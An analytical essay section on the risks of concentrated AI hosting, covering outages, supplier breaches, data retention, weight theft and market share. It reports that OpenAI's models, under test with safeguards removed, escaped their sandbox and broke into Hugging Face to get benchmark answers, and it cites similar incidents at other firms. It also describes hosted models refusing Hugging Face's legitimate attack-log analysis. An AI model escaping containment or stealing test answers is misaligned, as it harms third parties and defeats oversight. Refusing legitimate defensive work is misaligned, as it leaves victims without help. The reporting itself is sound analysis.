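A host that can reverse its mistakes quickly has less reason to delay urgent repairs than a company like CrowdStrike. Delaying a repair for a trial also helps less if the trial is unlikely to catch the fault. Subtle faults can pass a trial unnoticed, as the flattery in one version of GPT-4o did. Crashes show up quickly, so even a brief trial would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error. If the company had first tried the update on 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

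CrowdStrike now releases its patterns in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Cloudflare said in its 2025 plan that near-instant global changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", and by May 2026 it was introducing most changes to its settings gradually. One of its systems sends changes to customers on free accounts first and to the most critical services more slowly. Engineers still began more than 50 releases of that system in one week, so staged updates can be frequent. However, this order exposes free users to more of the risk from bad updates and makes the most important customers wait longest for repairs.

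A partial rollout offers very little protection against AI misuse. If a host sends a new classifier to 10% of accounts, someone with a working jailbreak can use one of the other 90%, or open new accounts until one lacks the update. Unlike a repair to a model's medical advice, which protects the first patients immediately, a repair to its weapons safeguards may protect nobody until every account has it. The host would do better to test the new classifier on recorded requests first, to see whether it crashes or blocks too much, and then switch it on for everyone.

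## Outages of AI services and the clouds beneath them

Companies that host AI models take down their own services much as Cloudflare did. On 14 July 2026, OpenAI changed how it directs web traffic, which sent too many ChatGPT users to too few servers. It reversed the change after about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI (2026) blames an incompatible settings update for another outage on 25 July, which disrupted logins and made ChatGPT, Codex and the API fail for some users. This was the company's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

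Most incidents are short. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* lists 51 incidents that Anthropic reported between 25 July and 22 October 2026. They typically lasted an hour and 11 minutes, and many affected only one model or feature. The companies also publish uptime, the percentage of time a service was working. The June figures below come from Anthropic (2026) and the September figures from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

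| Service | 90 days ending | Uptime | Equivalent hours down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website and app | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 |
| Claude API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude website and app | 4 September 2026 | 99.40% | 13.0 |
| Claude API | 4 September 2026 | 99.50% | 10.8 |
| ChatGPT | 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| OpenAI's APIs | 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 |

These figures depend heavily on what a company counts as downtime. OpenAI reported 100% uptime for Codex over the 90 days to 4 September, although it had reported errors in Codex on 3 September and twice in late July. At another time, it reported 99.26% uptime for ChatGPT as a whole but 99.95% for conversations, the part most people use. The overall figure was lower than any single component's, so it presumably combined faults that affected different components at different times. Someone who only used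 conversations would have had about a fifteenth of the downtime implied by the overall figure.

### Counting complaints

Ookla, which measures internet services, instead analysed 3.72 million problem reports that Americans made on its website Downdetector over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. Ookla called a day a "high-signal disruption day" if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the period.

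Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days across the four AI services in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, counting a day once for each service affected. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

The rise partly reflects how Ookla set the threshold. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the study. If every later day was busier, Claude's median for the whole period matches one of the quietest days after mid-July, at about the 15th percentile. A threshold of ten times that median is much lower than ten times a typical day in 2026. ChatGPT had a large audience from the start, so its threshold was higher. It had only two disruption days in early 2026, yet it had four of the five largest daily totals for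 any AI app, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Claude probably became less reliable as its use grew, but an increase from six to 51 does not mean that AI services failed eight times as often.

The user reports do not measure uptime or how long an outage lasted, as nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* notes. User reports also miss a lot of downtime. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which also relies on them, recorded 17 Claude incidents and 14 hours of downtime in the 12 months to August 2026. Anthropic's figures imply more downtime than that for the Claude website in the 90 days to 10 June alone.

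Ookla's totals also don't show whether rival services fail together. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the 90 days in the first quarter of 2026, so about five of the other services' 12 disruption days would overlap with Claude's by chance.

### Three services down on the same morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for part of the morning in the United States. The times below come from the companies' status updates, as reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), and from Notebookcheck, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

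| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 fails and recovers |
| 13:23 | Errors begin on other Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 13:50 | Anthropic lists the affected models: Mythos and Fable 5 and 5.1, and Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT and Codex begin to fail |
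| 15:25 | Only Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are still failing at Anthropic |
| 15:50 | OpenAI has applied a mitigation and is watching the recovery |
| 16:16 | The Claude errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident resolved |
| 17:07 | Grok is working again |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 Downdetector reports at its peak in the United States, while Claude drew about 1,400 and Grok about 1,200, though both were down for longer. The counts reflect the size of each audience more than the severity of each failure.

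Some alternatives kept working. Google logged no incident for Gemini, although Downdetector received about 500 complaints about it. Claude Sonnet 5 had recovered before the longer Anthropic outage began and was not listed as affected. OpenAI's incident covered components of ChatGPT and Codex but apparently not its main API. A business whose software called Claude could therefore probably have switched to OpenAI's API, but someone who moved from the Claude app to ChatGPT would have found it failing too.

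Switching to another model from the same provider does not always help. On 29 September a fault at Anthropic stopped many people from signing in or starting new chats. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) advised users who were already signed in not to sign out, and warned that some messages from that hour might not have been saved.

### Shared machines, displaced users or bad luck

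Early reports found no cause for the overlapping outages on 3 September, though some blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud. Notebookcheck found nothing in Azure's official history to support that. Two companies have since explained their own outages. An OpenAI spokesperson told USA Today that "a routing error" was responsible, and OpenAI later published a write-up. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes the company's apology to unnamed "impacted compute partners".

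Anthropic is an obvious candidate. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic uses it to answer customers' requests. Claude and Grok began failing within about seven minutes of each other, and Anthropic described its problem as an "infrastructure issue". IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) notes that Claude users saw "overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of computers.

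Anthropic has not confirmed the link, and some evidence points against it. Anthropic's *Claude Status* records that Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed together again on 22 September. Opus 5 again recovered more slowly than the other two, so these models may share a weakness within Anthropic's own systems. A common cause in Memphis still seems the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages, but this is an inference from their timing and a lease.

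It does not explain ChatGPT's outage, which began more than an hour later. Users of the first two services may have moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something like this may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search engine, all had outages on the same day. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests put Perplexity's site over capacity. But ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of users, should have been better able to absorb extra traffic in September 2026 than the smaller services would have been in 2024, when people were leaving ChatGPT for them. Extra traffic could still have exposed a routing fault, but nothing OpenAI told reporters suggests that it did.

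ChatGPT's outage could plausibly have overlapped with the other two by chance, but it is implausible that all three were unrelated. Suppose each service independently had a three-hour outage every two weeks, which is more downtime than ChatGPT or Claude reported that summer. All three would then be down together about once in 160 years. But if Claude and Grok failed for the same reason, the chance that an unrelated ChatGPT outage would overlap with theirs is about 2%. Such an overlap is unlikely on any given day but unsurprising over several years of frequent outages. A shared failure in Memphis and an unrelated fault at OpenAI therefore fit the evidence best.

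If Memphis was the cause, a customer who kept Grok as a fallback for Claude was relying on the machines of one Anthropic competitor for both. The lease also gives that competitor some control over Claude. Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) quotes Elon Musk reserving the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI engages in "actions that harm humanity", and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

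### When the cloud itself fails

Other failures have a documented cause in the cloud services that AI services run on. On 20 October 2025, AWS had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region. Amazon traced it to an automated system that updates internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A fault in the system left the address record empty, so programs could not find the database. Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, named AWS as the cause. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa also had problems. Nine days later, Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic for Microsoft's cloud customers, had a major failure.

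OpenAI (2026) describes a similar failure on 23 July 2026. An infrastructure provider, which OpenAI does not name, was doing routine maintenance on its network when its software mistakenly extended the work to devices that carried traffic in and out of whole regions, and removed routes that OpenAI's services needed to reach one another. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour, but only the provider could undo the change. When it did, its automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic activated in more regions and blocked legitimate requests, causing a second wave of errors. The incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes.

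OpenAI's many engineers could reduce the damage but not repair its source. A host that can patch its own model quickly still can't fix a fault in a network that another company runs. OpenAI now plans to spread important services over more regions and to practise recovering from the loss of one. Those measures would help with a regional failure, but less with one that spreads across a provider's whole network.

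### What a second provider is worth

Suppose a customer uses two services that each work 99.5% of the time, so each is down for about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.5% of 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

If some of the downtime has a common cause, the total is much higher. Let u be the fraction of time each service is down, and s the share of that downtime that is common to both:

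fraction of time both are down = s·u + [(1 − s)·u]²

| Share of downtime in common | Both down each year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

Even if 10% of each provider's downtime comes from causes that affect both, adding a second provider eliminates about nine-tenths of the downtime. The second provider is worth having, but someone who assumed that the two fail independently would expect only about a twentieth of the downtime that actually remains. A third provider with the same common failures would save only about another ten minutes a year, since nearly all the remaining downtime comes from causes that affect all three.

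The share of downtime that AI services have in common is hard to measure, but a rough estimate is possible from 3 September, when ChatGPT and Claude were both failing for about 93 minutes. That is about 12% of the 13 hours that the Claude website was down in those 90 days. If the website went down at the same rate all year and no other outages overlapped, it would be 3% of the year's downtime. Both percentages are uncertain, because the official uptime figures may give partial failures less weight and smaller overlaps may have gone unnoticed. A tenth is therefore reasonable for a bad quarter, but perhaps too high for a normal year.

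The table also leaves out the time it takes to switch. If a typical outage lasts 71 minutes, 44 hours of downtime means about 37 outages a year. Losing ten minutes at each switch would add about six hours of downtime, more than the common failures add in the table's 10% case. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026), by a German software writer, recommends a fallback on different infrastructure that the customer has already tried and can switch to without changing any code. Customers can test the fallback and prepare their code themselves, but making sure it runs on different infrastructure is harder because, as Notebookcheck notes, outsiders can rarely tell which providers share a dependency.

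A fallback may also fail because too many other customers chose it. If one large provider goes down and most of its customers switch to the same rival within minutes, the rival may not have enough computers to serve them. Two services that are normally independent would then fail together.

### Running a model oneself

Supporters of open-weight models reply that a copy on the customer's own hardware avoids these shared failures. Notebookcheck calls such a model more dependable than a second subscription, and Cornelißen calls it the most independent fallback. Neither gives figures for how often self-hosted models fail, so their claims rest on design rather than measured uptime. Hosts publish uptime figures, however imperfect, while a business has no reason to announce its own server failures.

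Self-hosted models fail too, and usually fewer engineers are available to restore them. A hosted service with 99.5% uptime is down for about 44 hours a year. A company server that breaks on Friday evening and isn't fixed until Monday morning is down for longer than that in one weekend. For a company that uses only one model and has nobody on call, a hosted service is probably more reliable.

As a fallback, though, a company's own unreliable machine can be better than a reliable service that shares a cloud with the first hosted service. Suppose the company's own model is down 2% of the time, four times as much as the hosted one, but never for the same reasons. Both would be down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 4.6 hours for two hosted services that have a tenth of their downtime in common. The company's model could be down for about 38 days a year and still be as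 good a fallback as the second hosted service.

A fallback model helps only if it runs on a machine that is independent of the hosted service. An open-weight model on a rented server in the same AWS region as the hosted service could fail along with it. The fallback also has to be good enough. Notebookcheck concedes that models small enough for ordinary devices do not match the large hosted ones, while Cornelißen thinks they are adequate for summaries, draft tests and most everyday work. A company that needs a frontier model for difficult tasks would have to postpone them until the host recovered.

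Self-hosting also makes companies' outages less likely to coincide. If a thousand companies each run their own model and each model is down 2% of the time, about 20 companies are without AI at any moment. If all of them rely on one host with 99.5% uptime, they lose a quarter as many hours, but they all lose service at the same time. The exponent a from the earlier worked comparison expresses how much worse it is for failures to happen together. At a = 1, self-hosting does four times as much harm as the single host, and at a = 2 it does about a twelfth as much.

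## Breaches at central providers

Unlike an outage, which ends when service returns, a breach can keep doing harm long after the provider has repaired its systems, because the thief still has the data. Rolling back the provider's machines to an earlier state has no effect on copies held elsewhere.

After a breach, the provider's options depend on what was stolen. The provider can cancel a stolen password or access key and issue another, because these work only while a server accepts them. Nobody can cancel stolen medical records, draft contracts or model weights. The weights run on any suitable hardware, whether or not the developer approves. When this kind of material is stolen, quick patching can only limit further losses.

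### A tampered update and a stolen key

In 2020, attackers hid their own code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many US government agencies used to monitor their networks. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Organizations that installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, got the attackers' code sooner than those that delayed. The attackers then focused on a smaller number of valuable targets, including federal agencies, mainly to spy on them.

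The security company FireEye detected intruders in its own systems in November 2020 and later alerted SolarWinds. Withdrawing SolarWinds' compromised update could protect customers who had not installed it, but it could not remove attackers from networks they had already entered. The host of an AI model also has a channel for sending changes to its customers. Someone who took control of that channel could rewrite the model's instructions or replace its weights for every customer at once, and the customers would have no file of their own to inspect.

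The second case involved Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online. When someone logs in to a hosted email account, the provider issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and its servers admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

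The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion using an alert its staff had written and an access log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The department told Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that someone was signing passes with its key, and nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had got the key.

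A customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, even though Microsoft ran the servers. This counts against the claim that a central provider is best placed to see what goes wrong. However, the board blamed Microsoft more than central hosting itself. It called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

In both cases the attackers could have reached many more victims than they chose to. Spies have a reason to be selective, because each extra victim raises the chance of discovery. Saboteurs might have used the same access against everyone.

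### Breaches at AI companies and their suppliers

Many of the recent breaches affecting AI companies began at a supplier. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its API website. Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied some of its data, and it gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, which protects OpenAI's users from another breach there, but people whose details had already leaked could only watch for fraudulent messages, as OpenAI advised.

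A longer chain of suppliers led to Anthropic. LiteLLM is a free program that companies use to send requests to different AI models. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records that an attack on the program affected thousands of firms. One was Mercor, which provides training data to major AI companies. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. About four terabytes were allegedly stolen, according to Tom's Hardware.

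In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* relays a Bloomberg report that the group combined a contractor's login details with guesses based on information from the Mercor breach. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond a supplier's systems. The episode suggests that one careless contractor with a login can undermine a restriction to approved users. But the group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

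The following month, one attack reached two AI developers. Attackers had put malicious code into TanStack, a free library that programmers use to build websites. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware affected two employees' computers and took a limited amount of credential material from its code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify an app as OpenAI's. OpenAI replaced the certificates but waited until 12 June to cancel the old one for Macs, because cancelling it immediately could have blocked genuine apps.

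OpenAI had been rolling out protections that would have stopped this malware, but the rollout was staged and had not yet reached the two computers.

Mistral, a French AI developer, also found an affected computer. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) says that hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* calls the hackers' claims unverified, and Mistral said it had no evidence of a breach of its internal infrastructure. The same free library exposed two competitors with separate models and servers.

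Fireworks hosts open-weight models and has more than 10,000 customers. It suffered two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). It discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, attackers got in through a cloud company that hosted its research machines. They took datasets and billing information, adding to the credentials stolen earlier. Notion, which makes workplace software, did not hear about the incident until 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

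Uber was another customer of Fireworks, a company that most of the drivers whose data was stolen had probably never heard of. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that the thieves used Fireworks' credentials to get into Uber's account there, and that at least 7,870 people were affected, according to notices in three states.

Stolen credentials can also spread the damage to other AI providers. After attackers breached Braintrust, which stored its customers' keys to AI services, Braintrust advised customers to replace those keys, according to SecurityWeek. Thieves sell this kind of access. Google's investigators, whom Greig quotes, found that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

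*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a search for breaches that, unlike those above, nobody had noticed. Researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a password. If anyone tried to use one, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked. They found break-ins at three hosts. None of the hosts knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026). Some prompts also leaked through middlemen who resold access.

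The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, removed three of them. A customer who spreads requests over many hosts is less exposed to any one outage but must trust more companies with the contents. The earlier worked comparison strongly favoured several fast hosts over a single one, but it left out this risk.

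### Keeping data to catch misuse

Many businesses negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider deletes their prompts and the model's answers once it has processed each request, so that a later breach cannot expose them. But this makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Each request may look innocent by itself, and the provider can recognize the pattern only if it has kept the earlier requests.

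Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days with Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it would not use the data to train new models, but that does not make the data less valuable to a thief.

Suppose an intruder can read both stored data and new requests as they arrive. With zero retention, an intruder who stays for a day gets one day of traffic. With 30-day retention, the same intruder gets 31 days. For an intruder who stays six weeks, as in the Microsoft case, the figures are 42 and 72 days. Retention therefore increases the loss from a one-day breach about thirtyfold, but less than doubles the loss from a six-week breach. It also means that the intruder may already have taken a month of conversations, however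 quickly the provider responds.

In the Dragos experiment, prompts leaked even when the researchers had requested zero retention. That setting protects customers only if every company that handles the request respects it, and it does not stop someone from copying prompts as they arrive.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to separate misuse monitoring from the stored data. Under Anthropic's newer scheme, businesses can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems check them for signs of misuse. Anthropic is introducing the scheme in phases from autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI learns the type of suspicious activity but its staff cannot read the content.

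These schemes should make it harder to steal every customer's data at once, but they have a weakness in catching deliberate misuse. Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, whose own staff can investigate. That works well when a thief is using a bank's stolen login, but much less well when the customer is misusing the model. The risk is probably acceptable because the scheme is designed for established businesses, but it would be a poor way to monitor anonymous accounts.

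### Stolen weights

If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the provider could no longer recall that model, because it could not reach the thief's copy. Withdrawing the hosted version would then mostly hurt customers, unless the thief was also using that version.

Such a theft could be over before anyone noticed. A fast response matters a great deal, but only until the copy is complete. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. Copying it at one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours, and the intruders in the Microsoft case had at least six weeks. If the provider limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days, which would give the provider some chance of interrupting it.

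A stolen model might even be more dangerous than one its developer released openly. A developer planning an open release has a reason to filter dangerous material from the training data, whereas a host may have relied on classifiers, which do not constrain someone running stolen weights. Filtering is therefore worth considering for hosted models too, in case they are stolen.

A thief would still need expensive hardware to run a large model, and a government that stole one might prefer to keep it secret. The theft would then expose fewer people to misuse than a public release would. But a hostile government is one of the users that restricted access is supposed to exclude.

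### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems used to measure how well AI can attack software. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and ran them without the classifiers that normally block it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the problems.

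Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. The intruder also read technical records of searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

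The dates below come from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), and DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The recorded actions begin |
| 11 | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts them out |
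| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI contacts it, unaware of its own part |
| 19 | OpenAI discovers signs of the escape and starts cancelling credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, learns that it already has, and realizes that its models were the intruder |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
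| 28 | OpenAI says its models also used accounts on four other services |

OpenAI took eleven days from the first recorded action to connect its models with the break-in, although the models started on its own servers. This is weak evidence about how well it monitors customers, because it had switched off much of the usual monitoring for the test. But it illustrates that keeping a model hosted-only controls who can use it, not necessarily what it does. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, as a developer can when nobody else has a copy.

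On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into three outside companies unnoticed earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three AI companies involved the same vendor. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

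### When a hosted model refuses to help

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intruder's thousands of actions with frontier models, which they used through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent to an outside provider during the analysis.

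A refusal like this is an unusual shared failure because the service is running and the safeguard is working as intended. The same classifier covers every ordinary customer, so any other victim with similar logs might have met the same refusal. Switching to a second hosted model will not help if its safeguards block the same requests. It is unclear how often different models' safeguards overlap in this way. Hugging Face at first wrote of "providers" in the plural, but Forlini reports that the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

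The AI researcher Andrew Ng saw the incident as a vindication of open models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Ng argues that a closed model launched the attack, the guardrails of other closed models obstructed the defence, and an open model helped it succeed. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but thinks that openness makes technology safer overall and that some AI companies exaggerate the danger to restrain their competitors.

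The part about the defence is convincing, because Hugging Face needed a capable model immediately and the one it could use was one it could run itself. The part about the attack is weaker. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after OpenAI had removed safeguards for a test, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards too. The attack is a good argument for containing tests properly, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the weights. GLM 5.2 is also available to attackers, who face no refusals when they run it themselves. Hugging Face was more cautious than Ng and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

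Supporters of hosting can point to trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. This would probably help in a future investigation, but it would not have prevented the refusals in July, which came from another company's models. A defender would have to join each provider's programme before an attack, and would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company. Defenders can also lose access abruptly, as users of Mythos 5 did during the suspension of June 2026. Attackers also have a reason to steal a trusted user's login, since it would give them a less restricted model. Trusted access is a good answer to unnecessary refusals, but Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model ready on one's own machines addresses more of these problems.

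### If every organization ran its own model

Running models in-house removes the central store of conversations but spreads the risk of theft across thousands of separate companies.

Suppose 10,000 organizations use AI, and any system, whether a large host or a company's own server, has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. If they all run their own models, about 500 suffer a breach in a typical year. If one host serves them all and a breach exposes everyone, all 10,000 are affected once every 20 years on average and none in the other years, which still averages 500 a year.

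Whether the single large breach is worse depends on what the thieves take. A patient whose medical record leaks is hardly worse off because a million other records leaked on the same day, and criminals can exploit only a limited number of victims at once. For data like this, the exponent a from the earlier calculation may be close to 1. It is probably higher for credentials, because thousands of companies have to replace them in the same few days while the thieves are already trying them. Government secrets can also be worth more together, because someone who reads the mail of two departments may learn things they couldn't learn from either department's mail alone.

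If a is about 1, the average number of victims is what matters. A host whose typical breach exposes only a tenth of its customers could be breached every two years and still do no worse than the separate servers in the example. Hosts can therefore make up for being attractive targets by separating customers' data, with different keys for different accounts. Microsoft's stolen key was so damaging because it gave access to nearly all accounts.

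The 5% for a company's own server is invented, and the true figure could easily be higher. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who look for AI systems that organizations have left exposed to the internet, steal credentials from them and use their computing power to mine cryptocurrency. But a company can keep its own model off the internet, which the provider of a public API can't do.

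Breaches of separate systems may not be independent either. The attack on LiteLLM affected thousands of firms because they used the same free program, much as SolarWinds' customers had received the same update. Organizations that run their own models also often get them from the same place, such as Hugging Face. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's models gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's private source code. A malicious intruder with that access might have been able to tamper with what Hugging Face distributes. Organizations that already had a clean copy of a model would have been safe until their next download, whereas customers of a hosted model get whatever the host is running.

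## Market concentration, official reviews and proposed remedies

The more people use a provider, the further a breach, an outage or a bad update there spreads. The figures for 2026 give very different impressions of how concentrated use is because they count different things.

ChatGPT dominates chatbot use among the general public. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives an estimate of 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, including 61.35 billion for ChatGPT. Looking up a recipe and checking a drug dose as a doctor each count as a session, so the figure is a better measure of how often people use ChatGPT than of how much they depend on it.

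Business customers are more evenly divided among AI providers. Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to American companies, counts a business as a provider's customer if it paid that provider during the month. Its sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Only 56.8% paid for any AI. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of the businesses must have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for any AI. Buying a second subscription is evidently not hard, though many of these businesses may use one for programming and the other for office work, with no plan to switch in an emergency.

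The dependence is also uneven among customers. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, most of them venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many hosts, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests there on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. These figures are a poor guide to the whole market, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and people who sign up for a service offering hundreds of models are unusually willing to switch.

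Hosted AI models run on cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's figures for worldwide business spending on that infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 61%, compared with 62% a year earlier, although the market had grown by 55% to $168 billion. The figures cover all kinds of computing, so AI work could be divided quite differently.

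The earlier worked comparison assumed that N models had equal shares, which reduced the harm from separate flaws to N^(1−a) of what it would be with a single model. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, that factor becomes

s₁^a + s₂^a + …

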